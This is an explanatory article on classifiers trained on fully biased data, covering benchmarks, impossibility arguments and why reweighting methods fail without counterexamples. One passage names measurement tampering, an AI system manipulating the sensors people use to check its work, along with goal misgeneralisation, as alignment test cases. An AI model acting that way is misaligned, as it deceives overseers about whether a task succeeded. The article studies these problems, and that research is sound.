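# Learning from fully biased training data: spurious correlations with no counterexamples

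## What are fully biased training data?

Fully biased training data are labelled examples in which some irrelevant property matches the label every time. They are a problem in supervised machine learning, where a program called a classifier learns to label new inputs, often images, from a training set that people have already labelled. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses an example in which every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can label these pictures perfectly by recognising grass and sand, and nobody will notice until it is given a picture of a cow in the desert. Researchers call the link between label and background a spurious correlation. Much of their work on spurious correlations assumes that the training set contains at least a few exceptions, but fully biased data contain none.

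Suppose a classifier has to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its training set has 1,000 zeros, all red, and 1,000 ones, all green.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled 0 | 1,000 images | none |
| Labelled 1 | none | 1,000 images |

The people who wrote the labels meant them to track the digit's shape, so shape is the intended feature. Colour is the bias feature, which matches the label in training but should not decide it. A red 0 is a bias-aligned example because its colour and label are paired as they usually are in the training set. A green 0 or a red 1 would be a bias-conflicting example. All examples that share one combination of label and bias feature form a group, so each cell of the table is a group, and two of the four are empty. The bias-conflicting ratio is the share of training examples that are bias-conflicting, here 0 out of 2,000. Data with a ratio of 0% are fully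 biased.

With more classes, more groups have no training examples. Ten digits and ten colours make a hundred possible groups, but a fully biased training set that pairs each digit with its own colour contains examples from only ten of them.

Standard training means looking for the classifier *f* that makes the average loss on the training set as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

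Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is an image, *y<sub>i</sub>* its label, *N* the number of images and ℓ a penalty for predictions that differ from the label. Minimising this sum is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), often listed as "vanilla" in tables of results. The sum does not refer to colour or shape, and in the example a classifier can bring it close to zero by using either one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes more generally that nothing in such training stops a model from using spurious cues alone, and that its accuracy can stay high on any test set that shares the correlation.

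### A few counterexamples, or none

If we recolour ten images in the example, five zeros in green and five ones in red, the ratio rises to 0.5% and the correlation coefficient between shape and colour drops only from 1 to 0.99. But a classifier that classifies by colour now gets ten training images wrong, while one that classifies by shape gets them all right, so the training loss slightly favours shape.

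A ratio of 0.5% is therefore a case of severe imbalance. The data still contain evidence that the label depends on shape rather than color, and a training method can try to give that evidence more weight, for instance by counting the ten images many times over. At 0% that evidence is missing, and more data of the same kind would not supply it, since another million red zeros and green ones would still include no green zeros or red ones.

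Published experiments often use training data that are almost, but not fully, biased. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, compared standard training with eight methods designed to counter bias, using training sets in which 0.5% to 20% of the images conflicted with the bias. At 0.5%, their set of coloured digits still had 230 conflicting images among 45,000, and their set of bird photographs had 24 among 4,795. Although 24 images are very little to learn from, a method that depends on finding conflicting images could still find some.

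*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the fully biased case by the correlation between *C*, the concept that the labels should convey, and *C′*, a competing concept. The correlation is exactly 1 in the training data but below 1 in the target data, which come from the setting where the classifier will be used. The second condition matters as much as the first because if colour and shape were perfectly correlated in the target data too, classifying by colour would do no harm.

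The vocabulary varies between papers. Daniels and colleagues call a spurious correlation "complete" if it has no exceptions and "incomplete" if it has some. Lee, Yao and Finn also write "complete correlation", and treat it as an extreme form of underspecification, which means that several rules fit the training data equally well. Other work calls the same data "100% biased". "Bias severity" runs opposite to the ratio, so it is high when conflicting examples are few. The intended feature is also called the intrinsic, core, target or task-relevant feature, or the signal. Some papers call bias-conflicting examples "bias-free", which is a little misleading because a green 0 still has a colour, just not the usual one. Training "without bias-free samples" means training at a ratio of 0%.

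### How a combination goes missing

Training data can become fully biased when they are collected at the wrong moment. Lee, Yao and Finn cite an examination of a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A standard classifier can learn to use the drain as a sign of the disease, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the ones it is meant to diagnose. The correlation is partial because some of the images don't show a drain, but it would be complete if a hospital took its X-rays only after treatment.

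Web images reflect the habits of the people who post them. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) took pictures of doctors and nurses from LAION, a very large public collection of web images, and ran a program that looks for properties tied to a class. It picked out "male" for doctors and "female" for nurses. Standard training on these pictures gave 92.42% accuracy on aligned test images and 43.98% on conflicting ones. Neither this case nor the X-rays shows a combination that was missing altogether, but a small sample can miss a rare combination by chance. If 0.5% of all pictures are conflicting and somebody collects 200 at random, the chance of getting none is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, about 37%. With 1,000 pictures, it falls below 1%.

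Sometimes the missing combination cannot occur when the data are collected. Daniels and colleagues see this as a concern for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One example they give is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it later. They also test their method on measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates the sensors that people use to check its work. In data without tampering, "the sensors show success" and "the task succeeded" are true of exactly the same examples.

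### The benchmarks

For experiments, researchers mostly build fully biased datasets on purpose, by colouring digits or by leaving photographs out. The same few names recur.

| Benchmark | Classes | Bias feature | Bias-aligned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ten handwritten digits | colour | each digit in its own colour |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of object | type of image corruption, such as noise or blur | each class with its own corruption |
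| BFFHQ | young or old face | gender | young women, old men |
| Dogs and Cats | species | brightness of the fur | dark cats, lighter dogs |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | waterbirds on water, landbirds on land |
| Waterbirds-CC | as in Waterbirds | as in Waterbirds | as in Waterbirds, with no others in training |
| CelebA-CC | presence of one facial attribute | a second facial attribute | the two majority groups, with no others in training |

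Researchers made Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 by adding the bias feature to standard collections of small images, and Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. BFFHQ is a selection from an existing set of face photographs, so its bias feature was already in the pictures. That makes it a harder test for any method that tries to change the bias feature and leave the rest of the image alone, because turning a young woman into a young man alters much of the face, whereas making a 0 green takes one operation on the pixels.

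CC stands for complete correlation. Lee, Yao and Finn made the CC versions by deleting the minority groups from the training data of existing benchmarks. CelebA, the source of the second, holds over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each annotated with 40 attributes, and the team built four tasks from it. They paired a slightly open mouth with lipstick, attractiveness with smiling, wavy hair with high cheekbones, and heavy make-up with big lips, using the first attribute of each pair as the label. Using the second instead would give an equally good task on the same photographs. Both CC benchmarks also include target data, a set of unlabelled images in which the two features don't always occur together. The training method may use these images.

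### What the accuracy figures measure

Ordinary test accuracy is of little use here, because a classifier that relies on the spurious correlation scores well on a test set with the same empty cells as the training set. Papers therefore report one or more of three other metrics.

Bias-conflicting accuracy is accuracy on only the conflicting test examples, which are the green 0s and red 1s. A classifier that uses only colour scores 0% on it.

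Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the bias feature does not predict the label. With two balanced classes, half of that test set is aligned and half conflicting, so a classifier that uses only colour scores 50%. The unbiased Colored MNIST test set in Lee and colleagues' evaluation study has ten classes, with 1,037 aligned and 8,963 conflicting images, so the same kind of classifier would score about 10%. Some papers instead report the plain mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy. By that measure, a ten-class classifier that has learned nothing about shape can score near 50% rather than 10%.

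Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate. It reveals failures that an average over the conflicting examples hides. For example, a classifier that always predicts "0" gets all the green 0s right and all the red 1s wrong, so its bias-conflicting accuracy is 50% but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. All three measures have weaknesses, mostly in how researchers use them to choose between versions of a model.

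### Standard training at a ratio of 0%

Seo and colleagues ran standard training on fully biased versions of four of these benchmarks. They trained a small three-layer network on the digits and ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the photographs, starting both from random weights. They used a fifth of the training set for validation, kept the version of the network that did best on it, and averaged the results of three runs.

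| Benchmark | Accuracy on aligned test images | Accuracy on conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 0.56% |
| BFFHQ | 99.32% | 37.96% |
| Dogs and Cats | 97.32% | 20.03% |
| Waterbirds | 95.09% | 21.74% |

Random guessing would get 10% of the conflicting digits and 50% of the conflicting photographs right. Every figure in the last column is lower, so these networks have learned something that leads them to the wrong answer.

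On the digits, the network learned colour and hardly anything else. The result for the photographs is less clear. A network that used only gender, and recognised it as reliably in conflicting faces as in aligned ones, would get only about 1% of the conflicting faces right. The network actually got 37.96% right, which suggests that it also learned something about age, though it may just be worse at recognising gender in old women and young men, whom it never saw in training.

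Accuracy on the conflicting digits rises quickly with a small number of counterexamples. In the same study, standard training got 37.84% of these digits right at a ratio of 1% and 76.79% at 5%. Lee and colleagues measured 27.04% at 0.5% in their evaluation study, but they used validation images annotated as aligned or conflicting to choose the version of the network, so their figure is only roughly comparable.

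At a ratio of 0%, validation can't reveal the problem, because the held-out images have the same empty cells as the rest of the training set. The digit network would look almost perfect on them. Seo and colleagues also tried picking the version that did best on the conflicting test images, which requires the kind of examples that the training set lacks. Accuracy on conflicting images then rose to 34.17% for Waterbirds, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and to 0.98% for Colored MNIST.

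## Can the training data show which feature is the right one?

Fully biased data contain nothing that favours the intended feature over the bias feature. In the example of red zeros and green ones, a classifier that goes by shape and one that goes by colour give the same correct answer on all 2,000 training images. The loss on an image depends only on the classifier's output and the label, so the two classifiers can have the same loss on every image. Their average losses are then also equal, however the images are weighted. A penalty on large network weights could still favour one of the classifiers, but for a reason unrelated to what the labels mean.

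Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, put this in terms of a network's parameters. They call a fully biased training set "diagonal", because its images fill only the diagonal of the table of shapes and colours. Let Θ<sub>diag</sub> be the set of all parameter settings that classify the diagonal images correctly, and let Θ<sub>shape</sub> and Θ<sub>colour</sub> be the settings that classify every combination by shape or by colour. Then

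$$\Theta_{\text{shape}}\subset\Theta_{\text{diag}},\qquad \Theta_{\text{colour}}\subset\Theta_{\text{diag}},\qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}}\cap\Theta_{\text{colour}}=\varnothing$$

Training that reaches zero loss ends somewhere in Θ<sub>diag</sub>, and the labels give no reason to prefer one part of that set over another. The set also contains networks that follow neither feature consistently, such as one that answers "0" for both green 0s and red 1s.

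### Two worlds with the same training set

A second argument applies to every learning algorithm, whether or not it minimises a loss. Suppose that in a shape world people label digits by shape, and in a colour world they label them by colour. In both worlds, somebody collects the same images, 1,000 red 0s and 1,000 green 1s. A red 0 gets the label 0 in the shape world because it is a 0, and in the colour world because it is red. A green 1 likewise gets the label 1 in both worlds, so the two training sets are identical.

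A learning algorithm takes a training set and returns a classifier. If the algorithm uses random numbers, for instance as initial weights, the classifier is drawn from a distribution. The training set is the same in both worlds, so the algorithm must return the same classifier in both, or draw it from the same distribution.

Now give that classifier a green zero. The right answer is 0 in the shape world and 1 in the colour world, so either answer is right in exactly one of them. The same goes for a red one. Averaging over all conflicting images, and over the random numbers if there are any, gives

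$$a_{\text{shape}}+a_{\text{colour}}=100\%$$

where *a* is the bias-conflicting accuracy in each world. At least one of the two accuracies is therefore 50% or lower, and no algorithm can guarantee more than 50%. Tossing a coin for each conflicting image achieves that guarantee on average. For unbiased accuracy on a balanced two-class test set, the best possible guarantee is 75%, which means getting all the aligned images right and half of the conflicting ones. With more than two classes, a classifier can also give an answer that is wrong in both worlds, so the sum is at most 100% and the limit of 50% still holds.

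This follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. It assumes that the algorithm receives only the training set and that the test images are the same in both worlds. A method could still score well on a particular benchmark. For example, it could get 95% of the conflicting digits in Colored MNIST right after training at a ratio of 0%, but it would get at most 5% right if the labels had meant colour. Mucsányi and colleagues make a similar point with an adversary who chooses the task after training and can always pick the feature that the model did not learn. They mark the case with only biased training examples and no test examples as "impossible to solve". They write that conference papers often claim to have solved it anyway, and usually rely on a hidden ingredient.

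Work on fully biased data calls the general problem "underspecification", a term taken from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad define an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information that the task requires. They propose measuring the degree of underspecification by considering all the models that an architecture can represent and finding the largest set whose members have low training and validation error but disagree almost everywhere on data from outside the training distribution. The degree is the share of all the models that belong to this set.

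*ZIN* (2022), a paper on learning from data that mix several unlabelled environments, gives a version of the two-worlds argument. It describes two processes that generate the same joint distribution of two features and a label, but a different feature has a stable relation to the label in each process. A model learned from that distribution fails for at least one of them. The paper claims that any distribution of the kind it considers can be generated by two such processes, so the problem also arises when the correlation is incomplete. For example, if the digit training set contains five green 0s labelled 0 and five red 1s labelled 1, shape explains every label, but so does colour if people mislabelled those ten images. The counterexamples therefore show that shape is the right feature only if their labels can be trusted.

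According to *ZIN*, knowing which environment each example came from can make the stable feature learnable. Recording the colour of each training image would not make it learnable when the data is fully biased, because the colours would only repeat the information in the labels. Mucsányi and colleagues make this point about methods that treat each value of the bias feature as a separate domain.

### What unlabelled target data add

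Suppose the algorithm also receives unlabelled target images, including some green 0s and red 1s. These images show that shape does not always predict colour. The algorithm can use them to train two classifiers that both fit the training labels but disagree on some of the target images. Ideally, one will classify by shape and the other by colour.

But the pile looks the same in the shape world and the colour world, so the argument above still holds when the unlabelled images are added to the training set, and the limit stays at 50%. Daniels and colleagues accept this in how they formulate the problem. Their method aims to produce one classifier for each concept that fits the labels, but it doesn't determine which classifier matches which concept. Somebody then has to pick the right classifier, and they suggest using a small number of target labels to do so.

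If two features both predict the training labels perfectly, one correct label on an image where they disagree would be enough to show which is right. Daniels and colleagues call the share of target images on which the features disagree the mix rate. At a mix rate of 10%, the probability that ten randomly chosen images include none of these is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so it makes more sense to pick images on which the features disagree and label those.

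In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) measured how much rewarding networks for disagreeing with each other varies the features they follow. They trained 100 networks on drawings of simple objects whose colour, orientation, scale and shape all matched the label. Without a reward for disagreement, all 100 followed colour. They then rewarded disagreement on images in which the features varied independently. Under the objective that moved the most networks away from colour, 67% still followed it, 17% followed scale, 14% shape and 2% orientation. Average accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution fell from 100% to 62.1%, so many of these networks were worse classifiers. A user who wanted a network that follows shape would still have to know which 14 to keep.

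### Which feature a network learns

Because the labels fit both features, which one the network learns depends on its tendency to favor some features over others. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a feature that help describe this tendency. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature matches the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature. In fully biased data, both features have a predictivity of 100%, so of these two properties, only availability can differ between them.

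In a 2021 study, Scimeca and colleagues tested such preferences directly. They named their set-up after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists watch which rule a person uses to sort cards. They trained networks on diagonal data, then scored the networks' answers on all combinations against each feature separately.

On drawings with three classes, a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour, scoring near 100% on it. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored about 33% on every other feature, as expected if they used only colour. The convolutional network also used some scale, then shape, then orientation. On photographs of faces, all three relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. The order held over ten random initialisations. None of the three facial features fully accounted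 for the networks' answers, so the networks may also have used something unlabelled. When the researchers left out the feature the networks relied on most, the networks turned to scale in the drawings and gender in the faces.

The preference can be strong enough for a network to ignore a large part of the image. Teney and colleagues used collages of a handwritten digit, a car or truck, a pullover or coat, and a house-number digit, all four of which matched the label. Standard training produced a classifier that was about 99% accurate when only the handwritten digit was informative and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when only one of the other pictures was. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes similar experiments from 2020, in which Shah and colleagues paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks. Larger networks,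 regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles all failed to make the models use the photographs. The 2026 work reports that a spectral method, which treats the top-ranked components as the most important features, finds networks that respond to the photographs.

Researchers disagree about what makes a feature easy. *Sometimes less is more* lists several definitions, including a decision boundary with few linear pieces, a function with low frequencies, and a feature that a linear classifier can read from the network before training. It argues that a feature that is easy by one definition is usually easy by the others. Scimeca and colleagues explain their ranking by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a function. Simple functions occupy far more of a network's parameter space than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. They estimated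 a feature's complexity by looking for the smallest network that could memorise the labels the feature implies.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation of why more data of the same kind does not help. It treats learning as compression, where the total description covers both the classifier and the labels that the classifier fails to predict. The learner prefers a more complex feature only when that feature shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the classifier. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

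In the digit example, suppose that a shape classifier takes *K* more bits to describe than a colour classifier. If a share ε of the *N* training images conflicts with the bias, correcting the colour classifier's mistakes costs about *H*(ε) bits per image, where *H* is the binary entropy. Shape becomes the cheaper description when

$$N\cdot H(\varepsilon)>K$$

At a ratio of 0.5%, *H*(ε) is about 0.045, so every thousand images offset 45 of the extra bits needed to describe shape. At 0% they offset none, and colour has the shorter description for any *N*.

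### Feature strength in text

Informal experiments on text suggest that a single number per feature can predict, in most cases, which of two features a model will use. In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to sort passages into two categories, Spanish code and English prose. When given the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. The experiments covered 37 two-valued features, such as formal or casual style and true or false claims. These gave 663 usable pairs of features, and each pair was trained with both ways of matching their values. Language models wrote the passages and checked that they had the right features.

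For each pair of features *A* and *B*, the outcome *d* was the average log-odds with which the classifier followed *A* rather than *B* on the missing combinations. The experimenters then looked for strengths *s* such that

$$d(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. Strengths estimated without a given pair predicted its winner in 92.4% of cases when training updated the whole model. For probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, the figure was 96.5%. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, so a detector for lies trained on fully biased data would probably learn something else.

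The strengths of the two features don't fully explain which one a model learns. When they were nearly equal, about 40% of the fully trained models gave the same answer to almost every passage, and retraining sometimes changed which feature was learned. How the features were paired could also matter. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to tell confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. An AI system did much of the work, and the person who wrote it up thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong.

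### A formula for the case with two empty groups

For a linear classifier, one can calculate the winner. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, analyse the last layer of a network, which receives each image as an embedding, a list of numbers computed by the earlier layers. They assume that the embeddings of each group follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance Σ. Changing the label and keeping the colour shifts the mean by Δ<sub>core</sub>. Changing the colour and keeping the label shifts it by Δ<sub>spur</sub>. If two of the four groups are empty in training, the weights β of the standard classifier satisfy

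$$\beta\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}})$$

The classifier thus uses both features, and its error rate on the two empty groups is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta^{\top}\Delta_{\text{spur}}-\beta^{\top}\Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\sqrt{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Let *c* and *s* be the sizes of the core and spurious shifts, measured against the spread within a group, so that *c*² = Δ<sub>core</sub><sup>⊤</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>Δ<sub>core</sub> and likewise for *s*. Substituting β into the formula shows that the error exceeds 50% exactly when *s* is larger than *c*. If the two shifts are also uncorrelated, the error on conflicting inputs becomes

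$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s^{2}-c^{2}}{2\sqrt{s^{2}+c^{2}}}\right)$$

With *c* = 2 and *s* = 3, the classifier gets about 96% of aligned inputs and 24% of conflicting inputs right. Swapping the two values, as if the other feature had determined the labels, raises accuracy on conflicting inputs to 76%. The two accuracies on conflicting inputs add up to 100%, as they must under the two-worlds argument.

The formula assumes a fixed embedding. In a deep network, training changes the embedding too, so *c* and *s* depend partly on the preferences described above. The formula best fits the probes in the text experiments, because they used fixed activations and mostly relied on the feature that shifted the average activation more.

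### Information that can break the tie

To do better than 50% in the world that matters, a method needs outside information. Four kinds recur in work on fully biased data.

| Outside information | How it favours one feature | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption that the bias feature is easier to learn | The method suppresses whatever a network learns most readily | The intended feature is the easier one |
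| A pretrained model | It has learned from other data, in which the features may come apart | The other data share the bias, or the model prefers the wrong feature |
| The judgement of a person or a teacher model | The judge names the irrelevant feature or rejects a classifier that uses it | The judge overlooks the feature or mistakes which one matters |
| A few target labels | A label on a conflicting image contradicts one of the candidates | The label is wrong, or none of the labelled images conflict |

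A pretrained model can supply information that the biased training data lacks. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that starting from a pretrained model also brings in the whole dataset it was trained on, which makes it hard to claim that a combination of features is new to the system. They add that this may not matter to somebody who only wants a system that works. For example, a pretrained image generator may be able to draw a green zero because its training data included other green things. It still needs a hint about what to change and what to keep, and that hint is often a name. In the text experiments, a prompt that named the intended feature usually moved the fully trained models towards it but barely affected the probes.

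The assumption that the bias is easier to learn is easy to make and fits many of the benchmarks. Colour is easier than shape in Colored MNIST, and gender is probably easier than age in BFFHQ, judging by the order of difficulty that Scimeca and colleagues found for faces in 2021. But the assumption would fail on their drawings if the labels had been meant to track colour, with shape as the bias feature. The networks already scored near 100% against colour, so standard training would have solved the task. A method that suppressed the easier feature would have pushed them towards shape and made them worse.

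Teney and colleagues mention traffic signs and medical image segmentation as real tasks where it makes sense to prioritise colour or texture over shape. The CelebA-CC tasks have the same ambiguity by design, since either attribute in a pair could be the label. A method that always suppresses the easier attribute can do well on one version of a task, but must then do badly on the other.

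## Why does reweighting fail without counterexamples?

Many methods for countering a spurious correlation reweight the training data, making some examples count more than others. Some of them assume that the bias feature is easier to learn and use that assumption to find the examples to weight more heavily. But even when the assumption is true, the extra weight has to go to examples that conflict with the correlation, and fully biased data have none.

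Suppose that group *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* training images, that the classifier *f* has an average loss of *L<sub>g</sub>*(*f*) on them, and that every image in the group gets the weight *w<sub>g</sub>*. The weighted training loss is then a sum over groups:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} w_g\,n_g\,L_g(f)$$

An empty group has no images whose losses could enter the sum, so it contributes zero whatever its weight.

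Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, 50 of which conflict with the colour bias. If each conflicting image gets a weight of 199 and each aligned image a weight of 1, each group has a total weight of 9,950, and a classifier that relies on colour no longer has a low loss. If none of the images conflict, no weighting can balance the two groups, because one is empty.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, and the reduction grows as conflicting images become rarer. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 50 conflicting images, the 10,000 weighted images provide about as much information as 199 equally weighted ones. With five conflicting images, each needs a weight of 1,999, and the effective sample size falls to 20. One wrong label among those five would then distort a fifth of the evidence against relying on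 colour.

Importance weighting, the general theory behind these weights, has a condition that fully biased data violate. Let *p<sub>g</sub>* be the share of group *g* in the training distribution and *q<sub>g</sub>* its share in the target distribution. Weights of *q<sub>g</sub>*/*p<sub>g</sub>* turn an average over training data into an average over target data, but only for the groups that occur in training:

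$$\sum_{g:\,p_g>0} p_g\,\frac{q_g}{p_g}\,L_g(f)\;=\;\sum_{g} q_g\,L_g(f)\;-\;\sum_{g:\,p_g=0} q_g\,L_g(f)$$

The last sum vanishes for every classifier only if *p<sub>g</sub>* is positive wherever *q<sub>g</sub>* is, which means that every group in the target distribution must also occur in the training distribution. If red 0s, green 0s, red 1s and green 1s each make up a quarter of the target data, the training set of red 0s and green 1s has no examples of the green 0s and red 1s that make up half of the target data.

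### Methods that use group labels

Group-balanced sampling draws equally often from every group, which on average weights each image in proportion to 1/*n<sub>g</sub>*. It can't draw from an empty group. If the program skips empty groups, it draws half its images from the red 0s and half from the green 1s, just as standard training on the example data does.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) concentrates on the group with the highest average loss:

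$$\min_f\;\max_g\;L_g(f)$$

In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the loss on that group is high. On fully biased data, the maximum covers only the red 0s and green 1s, and a colour classifier has almost no loss on either. To put more emphasis on small groups, one refinement adds *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant and *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training images in the group. This term would be infinite for an empty group, but there would still be no images to compute a network update from.

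Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer. It assumes that standard training has already produced internal features for both shape and colour, and that the last layer gives colour too much weight. The retraining set contains the same number of images from each group, so if any group is empty, the whole set is empty. DFR might still work with a balanced set collected elsewhere, if the network had learned something usable about shape. But that set would include labelled counterexamples, which are information from outside the original training data.

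Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that neither Group DRO nor DFR can be used when a group is empty. They tested both on groups that were nearly empty. They trained a ResNet-18 in the standard way, then applied each correction to it, using the true group labels. In the first four datasets below, each class had 400 training images, of which eight conflicted with the bias. The last dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, was naturally biased and had at least 93 training images in every group. The last three columns give the mean of the four group accuracies.

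| Intended feature / bias feature | Smallest training group | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightness of a square / brightness of the background | 8 | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| smile / opacity of a watermark | 8 | 51.3% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| blond hair / gender | 8 | 72.7% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| tumour / colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 8 | 55.3% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
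| maturity of a follicle / size of the follicle | 93 | 72.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

DFR gained about ten points when the smallest group had 93 images and between 0.4 and 7.9 points when it had eight. Group DRO does not follow this pattern. Its largest gain was on the tumour images, where the smallest group had eight. The datasets also differ in many ways besides group size, so the comparison is only weak evidence about what happens as a group shrinks.

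Delzer and Bender attribute DFR's small gains to the retraining images, which they took from the original training set. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of them correctly. It had memorised the few exceptions to the spurious correlation without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The loss on those images was therefore close to zero, so giving them a large weight changed very little. On the follicles, the network started at 81.6% accuracy on the retraining images, which left some errors to correct. Fresh images would probably have helped DFR elsewhere too, and its inventors recommend using them.

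The validation sets for the first four datasets had only two images in each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Whether the researchers picked a good version of a network was therefore partly luck.

### Methods that look for conflicting images

Group labels take a lot of work to collect, so other methods estimate which images conflict with the bias. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, lists the training images that it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training the final model. If the first model relies on colour, most of its errors will be green 0s and red 1s. On fully biased data, a model that relies on colour can get every image right. The list is then empty, and the second round just repeats standard training. Stopping the first round early may leave some errors, but they will all be on aligned images, such as a 0 in an unusually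 pale red.

Learning from Failure (LfF) uses losses instead of a list of errors. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side, one meant to be biased and the other meant to be debiased. The biased network minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss,

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and *q* is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is *p<sup>q</sup>* times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. With *q* = 0.7, an image with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence on training, while one with *p* = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The images that the network finds easy early on therefore dominate its training.

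This works because of a pattern Nam and colleagues observed in standard training. When the bias feature is easier to learn, the loss on aligned images quickly drops towards zero, while the loss on conflicting images rises at first and falls only later. They did not see this gap in Colored MNIST when they instead made colour the label and the digit the bias. Standard training then reached 99.97% accuracy on an unbiased test set.

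The debiased network minimises ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with each image *x* and its label *y* weighted by

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

where *f<sub>B</sub>* is the biased network and *f<sub>D</sub>* the debiased one. Suppose that a green 0 has a loss of 5 under the biased network and 0.5 under the debiased network. Its weight is 0.91. A red 0 with losses of 0.01 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.09. The weights thus push the debiased network towards the images on which colour gives the wrong answer.

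If every image is aligned, the formula still assigns weights, but there are no conflicting images for them to pick out. The weights instead rank aligned images by how hard each is for the biased network compared with the debiased one. Each weight depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so losses of 0.002 and 0.001 give the same weight as losses of 2 and 1. A high weight may go to a digit in an unusual shade, or to one on which the two networks differ by chance. Whatever the weights are, the debiased network can fit all the images by colour.

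The ranking might help on photographs, where the bias feature varies in strength. If the water behind a waterbird is barely visible, the biased network may have a high loss on that picture, and giving it extra weight could favour the bird over the background. But this requires the data to contain such pictures. The bias may well be easier to learn at a ratio of 0%, but LfF can only make use of this if the easier feature works less well on some images than on others.

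Environment inference divides the training set into parts, called environments, in which the bias feature predicts the label to different degrees. A second stage looks for a classifier that relies only on features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2023) quotes results for one such method, EIIL, on the ordinary Waterbirds benchmark, which includes some conflicting images. EIIL's worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, against 60.3% for standard training.

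In fully biased data, no division can produce environments that differ in this way. For any subset *S* that contains some red images,

$$P(\text{label}=0\mid \text{red},\,S)=1$$

and the same holds for green and the label 1. Colour is therefore just as stable as shape, however the method divides the images, and a search for stable features has no reason to reject it.

### From 0.5% to 0%

Jung and colleagues measured the effect of removing the last conflicting images. They started with training sets in which 0.5% of the images, or one in 200, were conflicting, and removed those images to make the sets fully biased. The table gives their unbiased accuracies on Colored MNIST, averaged over three runs. A network that used only colour would score about 10%.

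| Bias-conflicting ratio | Standard training | LfF | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.93% | 83.30% | −0.63 |
| 2% | 69.32% | 82.66% | +13.34 |
| 1% | 56.02% | 79.83% | +23.81 |
| 0.5% | 39.12% | 66.54% | +27.42 |
| 0% | 12.53% | 13.16% | +0.63 |

LfF's advantage grows as conflicting images become rarer, peaking at 0.5%, but almost disappears at 0%. The remaining 0.63 points are well within the variation between runs, as the standard deviation for LfF at 0% was 1.87 points. A result at 0.5% is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do at 0%, even though the two ratios look close.

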